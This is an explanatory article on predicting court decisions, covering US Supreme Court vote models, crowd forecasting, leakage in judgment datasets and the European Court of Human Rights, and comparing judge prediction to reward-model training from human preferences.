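# What court-outcome prediction models reveal about modeling idiosyncratic human judges

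## What does it mean to predict a judge, and how does this resemble training a reward model?

Legal judgment prediction uses statistical models to estimate how a court, or a single judge, will decide a case. Interest in predicting courts predates computers. In 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that he meant nothing more by law than "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Stiglitz (2026) traces the quantitative study of judges' votes back to the 1940s in *The Predictable Court*.

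Training an AI chatbot involves a closely related problem. Developers pay people, usually called raters or annotators, to compare pairs of chatbot answers and pick the better one. They then fit a reward model, a program that predicts which answer a rater will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Raters disagree about similar answers, as judges do about similar cases, so it matters whose judgment a model is predicting. Judges are better documented than raters because many of them decide cases in public, under their own names, for decades. Courts are therefore a good place to test how well a model can learn one person's judgment. The results are relevant to AI systems that have to learn what the person or body overseeing them would approve.

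### The court task

Prediction models differ in how much information they use. For the US Supreme Court's 2002 term, Theodore Ruger and colleagues ran an algorithm on six facts about each case: the circuit it came from, the issue area, the type of party on each side, the ideological direction of the lower court's decision, and whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim. Stiglitz's model, a large language model further trained on Supreme Court material, uses features of the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument, including how often each justice questioned each side. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), a language model receives only the facts of a case and one yes-or-no legal question. Another version adds a profile of the justice, with scores on fourteen tendencies computed from that justice's earlier opinions.

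The prediction target is nearly always a simplification. Stiglitz codes every vote as "reverse" or "affirm". *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) collects 85,000 rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court and reduces each to approval or dismissal, dropping mixed rulings and counting partial wins as full ones. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) uses child custody rulings from French appeal courts, where custody goes to the mother, the father, or both.

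Zambrano's study also contrasts pooled models, which learn from many judges' decisions as if the judges were interchangeable, with judge-specific models, which learn from or adjust to a single judge's record.

When several judges sit together, a model can predict an individual judge's vote or the outcome of the case, and success on one does not guarantee success on the other. If nine justices vote 5–4 to reverse and the model gets only one vote wrong, that of a justice in the majority, it predicts eight of the nine votes correctly but gets the outcome wrong. If the Court reverses 9–0 and the model predicts 5–4 to reverse, it gets four votes wrong but still predicts the outcome correctly.

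Votes on a panel are also correlated. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an experiment in which Guimerà and Sales-Pardo predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and the Court's voting history, ignoring what the case was about. They got 83% right. A forecaster can't use this method, because none of the nine votes is known in advance. When a judge sits alone, there are no other votes, so the prediction has to rely on the case and the judge's past. Raters usually resemble a judge sitting alone more than a panel. Zambrano's data fall in between, since each ruling is labeled with the presiding judge even where others may have sat on the case.

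### Measuring success

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It means little without the base rate, the share of cases with the most common outcome, because always guessing that outcome gives an accuracy equal to the base rate. Here are eight invented appeals and two invented models.

| Appeal | Judge's ruling | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dismiss | dismiss | dismiss |
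| 2 | dismiss | dismiss | dismiss |
| 3 | dismiss | dismiss | dismiss |
| 4 | dismiss | dismiss | dismiss |
| 5 | dismiss | dismiss | allow |
| 6 | dismiss | dismiss | allow |
| 7 | allow | dismiss | allow |
| 8 | allow | dismiss | allow |
| **Accuracy** | | 75% | 75% |
| **Macro-F1** | | 0.43 | 0.73 |

Model 1 has learned nothing about any of these appeals and would output "dismiss" for a blank page. Model 2 makes just as many mistakes but finds both appeals that succeed. The F1 score picks up the difference. For each outcome, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of real instances that the model catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

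F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Model 2 predicts "allow" four times and is right twice, so its precision is 0.5. It finds both actual "allow" cases, so its recall is 1 and its F1 for "allow" is 0.67. Its F1 for "dismiss" is 0.80. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each outcome, which is 0.73 for Model 2. Model 1 has an F1 of 0.86 for "dismiss" and zero for "allow", so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

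The Swiss benchmark shows the same thing with real cases. On the German-language rulings, always guessing "dismissed" has a micro-F1 of 80.3 (with one label per case, micro-F1 is the same as accuracy). The best model that Niklaus and colleagues trained, a version of the language model BERT, scored 77.1. On macro-F1, BERT scored 68.5 and the constant guess 44.5. Part of the accuracy gap probably comes from over-sampling approvals during training, which pushes a model towards predicting the rarer outcome. The constant guess is the better choice for someone who only wants to bet on the likelier result, but a lawyer needs the model to judge which appeals have a chance.

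Base rates differ from court to court and from judge to judge. At the US Supreme Court in the 2024 term, always guessing "reverse" would have got 65% of votes right, since the justices mostly agree to hear cases they suspect the lower court got wrong. Among the thirteen French judges Zambrano modelled separately, the share of rulings for the mother runs from 58% to 75%. Some of that spread may be a level difference (one judge leaning further one way across all cases), and some may come from judges seeing different mixes of families. Either way, a judge-specific model has to predict better than always guessing that judge's most common ruling.

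Beating a base rate may not show that a model has analyzed the case. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four leading language models on every argued case of the Supreme Court's 2025 term. They concluded that much of the models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment, with little analysis of the particular case.

Many models output a probability as well as a guess. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 70% of the votes given a 70% chance of reversal will be reversals. To measure calibration, Stiglitz sorts the predictions into ten bins by stated probability, compares the stated probabilities in each bin with the actual outcomes, and averages the gaps. The average gap for Stiglitz's model is about six percentage points, which is good. But calibration alone proves little. If Model 1 had attached a 75% probability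 to every "dismiss", it would be perfectly calibrated but no better at telling cases apart.

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result (coded 0 or 1), penalises both faults, and lower is better. Stiglitz reports 0.17, against 0.35 for a rule that predicts reversal with certainty for every vote. A rule that gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal would score about 0.23, so the margin over this stronger baseline is much smaller than the published comparison suggests.

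These scores are meaningful only on a held-out test set, meaning cases not used in training, because a large model can memorise the cases it was trained on. Stiglitz trained on the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested on 2024. The usual method of splitting cases at random would have let the model learn the tendencies of the 2024 term from other 2024 cases. This is a form of leakage, the use of information that nobody would have when making a real prediction. Testing on a single term leaves a small sample, however. On sixty cases, a model that is right 75% of the time in the long run will score between about 64% and 86% in nineteen terms out of twenty.

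### Training a reward model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons from raters and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

A standard reward model takes in a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number. Raters never supply that number. They see a prompt with two answers, A and B, and pick one. The bridge between picks and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives in this form:

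P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference.

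Training fits the scores to the raters' recorded choices. For each choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater picked. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the raw scores have no absolute meaning, the same work recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects.

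The base rate is less likely to mislead when the data are pairs of answers. Which answer counts as A is arbitrary, so if the order is random, always guessing A scores about 50%. But Lambert lists a preference for verbosity among the known biases in preference data, so "pick the longer answer" may be the rule that a reward model has to beat.

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, another language model can grade the answer against a written rubric, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

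### Judges and raters

The judge corresponds to the rater in reward modeling, the case with its two sides to the prompt with its two answers, and the ruling to the preference label. The arithmetic is also similar. A simple court model can apply the logistic function to one score for the case to get a probability of reversal, while a reward model applies it to the difference between the two answers' scores.

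An ordinary reward model is also a pooled model. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that its score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is choosing. If one rater likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, training pulls the scores of formal and casual answers together, and the model suits neither rater.

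*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) argues at length that annotators resemble judges. Both apply broad principles to situations that nobody foresaw, and both have to choose when principles conflict. In the paper's example, a user who feels tired and can't concentrate asks a chatbot for advice. The best reply depends on whether the annotator prioritizes being accurate, referring the user to a doctor or calming the user.

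Predicting a judge differs from training a reward model in several ways, the first being that a ruling comes with reasons, while a preference label records only a choice. A Swiss ruling has a section of legal considerations between the facts and the order. Court clerks told Niklaus and colleagues that this section takes about 85% of the drafting time (about half in penal cases). These written reasons are evidence of what the judge weighed, but they can also reveal the outcome if they are accidentally included in the model's inputs.

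The law constrains judges more in some fields than in others. Zambrano chose French custody disputes because the Civil Code lists factors that a judge may consider but doesn't specify how to weigh them. Minnesota's custody statute, by contrast, requires detailed findings on each of twelve factors. Judges are therefore most comparable to raters where the law leaves them the most discretion.

Raters have written guidelines instead, but accounts differ on how detailed these are. Lambert describes intricate documents full of corner cases. Buyl and colleagues say that instructions are typically limited, and quote Anthropic's statement that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful. They also tried to measure how often raters depart from a plausible set of 21 principles, by having GPT-4o judge pairs of answers against them. Where at least one principle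 favoured an answer and none opposed it, raters chose the other answer in 29% of cases in an Anthropic dataset and 14% in a second one. The raters had never been given these principles, so the figures don't show how often they disobeyed instructions, and any errors GPT-4o made also affect the figures.

A higher court can also reverse a judge's rulings. Some judges presumably rule with that in mind, so their records mix their own views with guesses about how the higher court would rule. Raters' judgments can't be appealed, and the nearest equivalent is quality control. The first weeks of a data contract go partly to calibration, according to Lambert, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches.

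Judges also usually decide under their own names, while raters are usually anonymous to whoever uses their labels. But researchers can't always use judges' names. France makes it a crime to reuse them to analyse or predict judges' behaviour, with penalties of up to five years in prison, and Zambrano had to replace every name with a word from the dictionary.

The biggest difference is the amount of data per person. Zambrano's thirteen judges have between 308 and 824 rulings each, and a justice who sat throughout the period that Stiglitz covers has about a thousand votes. In PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from people in many countries, Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per person, though professional raters presumably label many more. An estimate of how often someone prefers, say, the more formal answer has a standard error of about 20 percentage points with six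 choices and about 3 with 300.

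## How well can the votes of individual US Supreme Court justices be predicted?

The US Supreme Court has nine justices, who normally all sit on every case. Its term opens in October, and by about the end of June the Court has decided fifty to sixty argued cases. In each case, the two sides file written briefs, and their lawyers answer the justices' questions at oral argument. Weeks or months later, the Court publishes its decision and each justice's vote. Over the past twenty years, the best-known models have predicted between two-thirds and three-quarters of these votes correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds because the justices vote to reverse so often that always guessing "reverse" would also be right much of the time.

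### Six facts against 83 experts

The first big public contest covered the term that opened in October 2002. It compared the algorithm of Ruger and colleagues, which used six facts about each case, with 83 legal experts (71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers), 38 of whom had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Both sides made their predictions before oral argument. The experts could read anything they liked, and each predicted only cases in their own field. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) is the same team's short account of the contest.

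The algorithm used classification trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions. The team built them from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. In the tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, a liberal decision in the lower court led straight to a prediction that she would vote to reverse. Two affirmative action cases from that term, *Grutter v. Bollinger* about a law school and *Gratz v. Bollinger* about undergraduates, had the same six inputs, so the algorithm predicted a vote to reverse in both. O'Connor voted to reverse in *Gratz* but not in *Grutter*, so no rule using only those inputs could have predicted both votes correctly.

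Even so, the algorithm predicted 51 of 68 cases correctly (75%), while the experts were right in 101 of 171 predictions (59%). On individual votes, the algorithm was about as accurate as the experts (67% and 68%). The algorithm did better on cases largely because O'Connor often cast the deciding vote, and the experts predicted her votes worse than any other justice's. The experts did best on the most liberal and most conservative justices and worst on those in the middle.

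The algorithm's advantage over the experts is less certain than it looks from the percentages. A majority vote of the experts on each case gets 40 cases right and 21 wrong, with 7 ties. The p-value for the difference between this record and the algorithm's is 0.07 or 0.26, depending on how one counts the ties. The experts were better on narrow procedural questions. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, a dispute about moving a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the algorithm predicted a 5–4 reversal.

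### Two centuries of votes

Ruger's trees worked for only one set of nine justices. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, built a model that keeps working when justices join or leave the Court. They tested it on the terms from 1816 to 2015, which include about 28,000 cases and more than 240,000 votes. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Its inputs include facts about the case and how often each justice has previously voted to reverse, voted in a liberal or conservative direction, or dissented, compared with the Court as a whole. To predict each term, they trained the model only on earlier terms.

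Katz and colleagues' model correctly predicted 71.9% of votes and 70.2% of cases. The strongest simple rule they tried, guessing whatever outcome had been most common over the previous ten years, got 66.2% and 67.5%. The model used two centuries of data and about 1,500 columns of input, but beat this rule by less than six percentage points on votes and less than three on cases. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the researchers picked the ten-year window knowing that it worked well on these same cases.

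The long-run average also hides a recent decline. Under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005, the model's accuracy fell relative to both the ten-year rule and always guessing "reverse". The model also uses the time since oral argument as an input, which isn't known on the day of the argument. That input helps because the Court's fastest decisions are nearly all unanimous. When Stiglitz re-ran the model on the 2024 term using only what was known at argument, it got 73% of cases right, the same as always guessing "reverse".

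### Adding oral argument

Researchers had good reason to expect that the justices' questions would help predict their votes. In a sample of 28 cases, Roberts found that the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time. Dickinson's *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2019), which predicts each justice's vote from that justice's own questions, lists several earlier attempts that used less obvious signals. A model using the pitch of the justices' voices predicted 56% of votes correctly, which is worse than always picking the petitioner (the side that brought the appeal). Another model, which combined the number and pleasantness of the questions with measures of ideology, predicted 73% correctly.

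Stiglitz describes how Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen used oral argument in a full forecasting model in 2019. Their method, boosted decision trees, builds trees one after another, giving more weight each time to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Using facts about the case and data from the argument transcripts, they predicted 74% of case outcomes correctly for 2005 to 2015, against about 68% for always picking the petitioner. Using facts about the case alone, they did worse than always picking the petitioner. They split the cases at random instead of by term, and the resulting leakage probably makes 74% a little high as an estimate of real forecasting accuracy. They predicted only who won, not how each justice voted.

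### A language model trained on the Court

Stiglitz's model starts from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters. Training it took three or four hours on a single chip, but preparing the data took more work. Other language models first turned the documents in each case into a structured summary. The summary covers the legal issues, the likely consequences of adopting one rule or another, how many questions each justice asked, the tone of the questions and who interrupted whom. Stiglitz left out press commentary and the date of the decision. Given a justice and a case, the trained model outputs the probability that the justice will vote to reverse.

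The probability that the Court reverses depends on how correlated the justices' votes are, as well as on each justice's own probability. Suppose that each justice has a 60% chance of voting to reverse. If they vote independently, the chance of at least five votes to reverse is 73%, but if they always vote together, it is 60%. Stiglitz therefore simulates each case 10,000 times, with a shared random factor, sized using validation data, that pushes all nine justices in the same direction. The model's forecast is the share of simulations that end in reversal.

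Here are Stiglitz's results for the 2024 term, including re-runs of two older models.

| Method | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| The same model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Katz and colleagues' random forest, with inputs known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues' trees, slightly simplified | 68% | 72% |
| Always guessing "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
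| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |

The model is more accurate on cases than on votes, but so is always guessing "reverse." The model leads that baseline by about nine points for both cases and votes.

The model's nine-point lead at the case level amounts to five cases. The Court reversed in 41 of the 56 cases and affirmed in 15. The model correctly predicted 7 of the 15 affirmances and wrongly predicted that the Court would affirm in 2 of the 41 reversals, so it got 46 cases right, compared with 41 for always guessing reversal. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 70% to 90%. A fairer test uses only the nine cases where the model and the constant guess disagreed. The model was right in seven of them and the constant guess in two. A fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about 18% of the time. The model may well be better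 than the constant guess, but one term has too few cases to establish that.

The lead on votes, about 45 out of 501, is firmer evidence, but votes in the same case tend to be correlated, so it is weaker than the same lead over 501 independent decisions. Stiglitz also reports that the model was right about every case in which it was at least 75% confident. Judging by the spread of its probabilities, these were perhaps a quarter of the term's cases.

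### The crowd

FantasySCOTUS is an online league in which people predict every justice's vote. Josh Blackman, who co-wrote the random forest paper, founded it in 2009. In *Justice Alito* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), he recalls that the best players correctly predicted up to 85% of cases, while the algorithm built alongside the league peaked at about 70%.

In Stiglitz's main comparison, the model correctly predicted 82% of case outcomes in the 2024 term and this crowd predicted 76%, a difference of about three cases. The crowd's score can change by more than that from one term to the next. It was 83% the term before, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). The crowd was better at predicting individual votes, with 81% correct to the model's 74%. Stiglitz notes that the comparison is uneven because players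 can read commentary and wait until just before a decision, while the model's prediction is fixed when oral argument ends.

The league's winner that term, a political science student in London named Kirill Muzyka, did far better than either. Muzyka scored 4,840 points out of 4,950, which at ten points a vote is 484 of 495 votes, or 98%. Luck alone can't explain a lead of 17 percentage points over the crowd on that many votes, though the top player in any league has probably been lucky, and late predictions help. Going by the league's figures, the justices are much more predictable than any of these models makes them look, at least for someone who listens to every argument and doesn't have to commit early.

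### Could the model have seen the answers?

Llama 3.1, which makes the predictions, came out in July 2024, before the term opened, so its training data can't have included the outcomes. Testing on a later term doesn't prevent leakage through the case summaries, though, because the language models that wrote them may have been trained on text about the decisions. Stiglitz calls these models only "frontier LLMs", without naming them or saying when their training data ended. The Court had decided all the test cases by the summer of 2025, and Stiglitz's article is dated April 2026. A model trained on text about a decision could have described the winning side's argument as the stronger one, or a justice's question as more hostile than it sounded.

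The version without oral argument used summaries of the same briefs and lower-court decisions, and it got 40 of 56 cases right, one fewer than always guessing "reverse". It should have done much better if those summaries had revealed the outcomes, so this is some evidence that they didn't. The outcomes could still have influenced the oral argument features, because a language model may have had to judge how friendly each question was. Predictions made before the decisions would avoid this problem, and Stiglitz has been posting them for the 2025 term.

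### Which justices are predictable?

In Stiglitz's study, the model got 86% of votes right for Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, the two most liberal justices, but only 70% for Clarence Thomas and 67% for Samuel Alito, the two most conservative. Alito's figure was the lowest of the nine. Many political scientists think that the justices mostly vote for the policies they favor. If so, the justices furthest to the left and right should be the easiest to predict, and those in the middle the hardest. The results fit this theory only for the liberal justices.

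These raw accuracies don't account for each justice's base rate, but it can be calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Stiglitz reports. The table below lists the justices roughly from most liberal to most conservative. The "extra votes" column shows how many more of each justice's votes the model predicted correctly than always guessing "reverse" would have. These figures are accurate to within one vote. The last column describes how much the oral argument data helped.

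| Justice | Model | Always "reverse" | Extra votes right | Gain from oral argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | 68% | 10 | large |
| Jackson | 86% | 71% | 8 | large |
| Kagan | 71% | 64% | 4 | modest |
| Roberts | 77% | 73% | 2 | modest |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% | 0 | negligible |
| Barrett | 70% | 66% | 2 | negligible |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 55% | 8 | large |
| Thomas | 70% | 59% | 6 | negligible |
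| Alito | 67% | 56% | 6 | negligible |

Seen this way, the ideological account does better than Stiglitz suggests. Brett Kavanaugh and Roberts look predictable mainly because they vote to reverse so often, and for Kavanaugh the model does no better than guessing "reverse" every time. The model improves on that guess most for justices at the Court's ideological ends and least for those in the middle. Ruger's experts showed the same pattern in 2002. An earlier version of the random forest, in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014), also owed part of its success in predicting votes to justices far from the center. But each row of the table covers only 53 to 57 votes, so the difference between six extra correct predictions and two could easily be chance.

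A gap remains between the two ends, and Stiglitz offers several explanations. One is that Alito and Thomas hold legal views that sometimes conflict with their politics. In *Thompson v. United States*, the question was whether a law against false statements to a bank regulator covers statements that are misleading but true. The model predicted that both justices would side with the prosecution, as they often do. They voted for the defendant, perhaps because the law's text uses only the word "false". In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, about a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check their visitors' ages, the model predicted that both would vote against the law on free-speech grounds. They voted to uphold it.

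Stiglitz suggests that the model relied too much on ideology in the first case and too much on legal doctrine in the second. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could account for almost any mistake. A more testable explanation is that a justice's predictability depends on which cases the Court chooses to hear. Conservatives hold six of the nine seats and have more control over that choice, so many of the hard cases divide conservatives from each other. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, for example, Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion on procedural grounds, while Alito and Thomas dissented. Fewer cases split the liberal justices. If this is right, Sotomayor and Jackson would become harder to predict under a liberal majority, even if their views stayed the same.

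### Who gives it away at argument?

Adding the oral argument data raised accuracy by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Neil Gorsuch. For Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito and Amy Coney Barrett it made little difference, and in a few instances accuracy fell slightly. Stiglitz thinks the big gains have two different causes. Without the argument data, the model did about as well on Sotomayor and Jackson as on most of the others, so the improvement probably means that they reveal how they will vote when they ask questions. On Gorsuch, the model without the argument data was right only about 55% of the time, no better than always guessing "reverse". The facts of a case apparently reveal little about how he will vote, so there was more left to learn from the questions.

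Muzyka's experience as a player mostly matches the model's results. Muzyka says Sotomayor and Jackson often make their positions clear at argument, while Roberts, Thomas and Barrett are more reserved. But Muzyka also puts Alito among the clearest, and Alito's questions did not improve the model's predictions. Muzyka listens for friendly questions that help a lawyer's argument, because justices rarely ask them of the side they will vote against. Stiglitz's features include the tone of questions towards each side, but they may miss cues that an attentive listener would hear in Alito's questions. The discrepancy may instead be noise, because the test included only 55 of Alito's votes.

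None of this shows that oral argument changes anyone's mind. A justice who had already decided and asks hostile questions is just as easy to predict as one whom the argument persuaded.

The same kinds of cases were also easy for both the model and the player to predict. The model predicted 86% of votes correctly in 6–3 cases, many of which split along ideological lines, but only 66% in 7–2 cases and 75% in unanimous ones. It was right in 90% of cases decided in June and 67% of those decided from March to May, although the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings in June. Muzyka finds technical disputes about the wording of statutes harder than famous constitutional cases, because the justices often come to them without firm views.

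### General-purpose language models

Stiglitz trained a model for this one task. It is much easier to give a general-purpose chatbot the case materials and ask how the Court will rule. Blackman wrote in April 2026, without giving figures, that this is now far more accurate than the league's old algorithm, which took hours of preparation. Stiglitz cites a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which prompted models got between 76% and 82% of cases right for the 2023 term, compared with 83% for the crowd. That result is much stronger if the models' training data ended before the decisions came out.

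Stillwell and Harrington tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on the 2025 term. All four models were released before that term opened, so they could not have had access to the outcomes unless they could search the web. Stillwell and Harrington found some of the predictions surprisingly accurate, but concluded that the usual measures overstate how good the models are. The models relied on the justices' ordinary ideological alignment and predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

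A model could predict a respectable share of votes correctly while wrongly predicting a split in unanimous cases. Suppose it predicts that the six conservatives will outvote the three liberals in every case. When that happens, it gets all nine votes right. When the three liberals join the conservatives in a unanimous ruling, it still gets six of the nine votes right and names the right winner. In the 2024 term, 23 of the 56 cases were unanimous.

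Forecasts of single cases can also get the winner right and the details wrong. *Chatrie v. United States* concerned police use of a "geofence" warrant, which collects location data from every phone in an area. After the argument, the National Law Review published forecasts from three commercial legal AI systems. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the lower court's ruling against Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. But the Associated Press had reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants, as Feldman (2026) recounts in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* The Court ruled 6–3 that collecting Chatrie's data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The AI systems predicted the direction of the ruling better than the reporters did, but none predicted the correct vote count.

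In *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*, The Economist reported that its language-model forecaster, SCOTUSbot, predicted President Trump would lose the birthright citizenship case 8–1. Trump did lose, but the Washington Post had also rated the administration's chances as extremely low before the argument, so the outcome was not hard to predict.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since Stillwell and Harrington's test. Nobody seems to have published forecasts from these models for the 2026 term, which opened in October and has most of its decisions still to come.

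## How much court prediction is reading an answer already in the text?

The US Supreme Court is unusually convenient to study because the briefs, the lower court's decision and the argument transcript are all public before the justices rule. For most courts, researchers can easily get only the judgment, which the court writes after deciding. They usually remove the verdict and train a model to recover it from the remaining text. Some of these models score above 90%, but the remaining text may give the verdict away. If it does, the score is weak evidence of how well the model could have predicted the decision beforehand.

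This is also leakage, which can occur in data from raters too. In court research, information that a real forecaster wouldn't have gets into the data in several ways, and preventing one doesn't prevent the others.

### How the answer gets in

The text most obviously gives away the answer when it states the result. A judgment usually states its outcome more than once, so deleting the final order isn't enough. In *Palau-Martinez v. France*, a 2003 case at the European Court of Human Rights, the legal reasoning includes the words "The Court has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14". *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a dataset of about 91,000 US legal outcomes whose first version had this fault. A language model had extracted the facts of each case, but it often copied verdicts and awards along with them. Around a fifth of the opinions also dealt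 with events after the result, such as requests for lawyers' fees, which reveal that one side has already won.

A court can also reveal the outcome without using any outcome words, through the facts it chooses to include. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why the "facts" section of a judgment differs from what anyone knew before the hearing. The two sides give conflicting accounts, witnesses change their stories, and the court has to decide whom to believe. It then leaves out whatever turned out not to matter. Suppose an employee says that the company fired her and the company says that she resigned. If the court believes the company, the judgment may simply report that she resigned on 3 March. The judgment then states as fact what was only the company's allegation before the hearing, and that fact more or less settles the claim.

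Random splits also leak information, so it matters that Stiglitz tested on a later term. Other leaks come from individual inputs that nobody knows until later, such as the date of the decision. Medvedeva and McBride cite a model for construction disputes that uses the value of the claim. This value is a legitimate input if it means the sum the claimant asked for, but not if it means the sum the court settled on.

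A language model can also get the answer from its training data, which may include accounts of the decision. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, illustrate the risk with programming problems. The training data of the original GPT-4 ended in September 2021. It solved most problems that the contest site Codeforces had published before then, but not later ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorised solutions. They add that a sudden drop in performance after the training cut-off is good evidence of memorisation, but the lack of a drop doesn't rule it out.

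Neither deleting outcome words nor testing on later cases addresses the selection of facts. The only complete remedy is to use documents written before the decision.

### Three tasks with one name

Researchers have used the word "prediction" for three different tasks, which Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023) distinguish in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by outcome after removing the verdict, usually from the facts section. Outcome forecasting means predicting a decision from material that existed before the court made it. The first two are retrospective classification, since they recover an outcome from text written after the decision.

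Retrospective classification is useful for some tasks. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues wanted to find eviction cases among all published Dutch judgments and record who won, which people had previously done by hand. A model for that task is supposed to read the outcome in the text. Categorisation can also help legal scholars see which kinds of facts go with which results. But it is a mistake to present the accuracy of such a model as a measure of how well it would advise a client whose case is pending.

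Court prediction often means reading an answer already in the text. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them, about 7%, used data suitable for forecasting. For another three, they couldn't tell because the data were private. Among the papers they cite, the highest reported accuracies are 99% for French courts and 98% for the European Court of Human Rights. The 12 suitable papers report scores between 56% and 79%. These scores come from nine courts with different base rates, and some are not accuracies, so the range is a poor guide to how predictable courts are. But the highest scores clearly came from the easier task of identifying outcomes the text already revealed.

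Even 7% may be too high. The survey checked whether the input data existed before the decision, but not how the researchers split the cases. The 12 papers include one by Katz and colleagues, whose random forest uses the time since oral argument, and one by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, who split the cases for their boosted trees at random.

Medvedeva and McBride accept training on old judgments and think it may even help, as long as the test uses only information a real user would have. They suggest that the most reliable test is to collect documents from pending cases, record the predictions and wait for the court to rule.

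### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Researchers often study it because its judgments are online, in English, and divided into standard sections. The court also publishes some documents written before the judgment, so researchers can test how well models predict outcomes without the later text.

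In the best-known early study, *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues took 584 cases about torture and inhuman treatment (Article 3), fair trials (Article 6) and private and family life (Article 8). The court had found a violation in half of the cases, so guessing would score 50%. For each case, they counted common words and short phrases and grouped related phrases into topics. They then classified the cases with a linear support vector machine, a program that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The best combination of features got 79% right on average.

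Aletras and colleagues removed the section announcing the result. They wanted to predict outcomes from the parties' applications and briefs but had no access to these, so they used the Court's own account of the facts as what they called a crude proxy. They acknowledged that the Court might have tailored that account to fit its decision, but gave three reasons for thinking the effect was limited. The Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established. It has to look impartial, so it is unlikely to leave out crucial events. And the parties usually agree on the facts and dispute only whether those facts amount to a violation.

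These arguments are reasonable against gross distortion but weaker against small differences of wording and emphasis, which are enough for a model that counts phrases. Such differences would also weaken the study's evidence about judges. The facts predicted outcomes better than the legal arguments did (76% against 62%), and Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. If the Court partly writes the facts to suit the outcome, the facts would correlate with outcomes even if the judges had decided on purely legal grounds.

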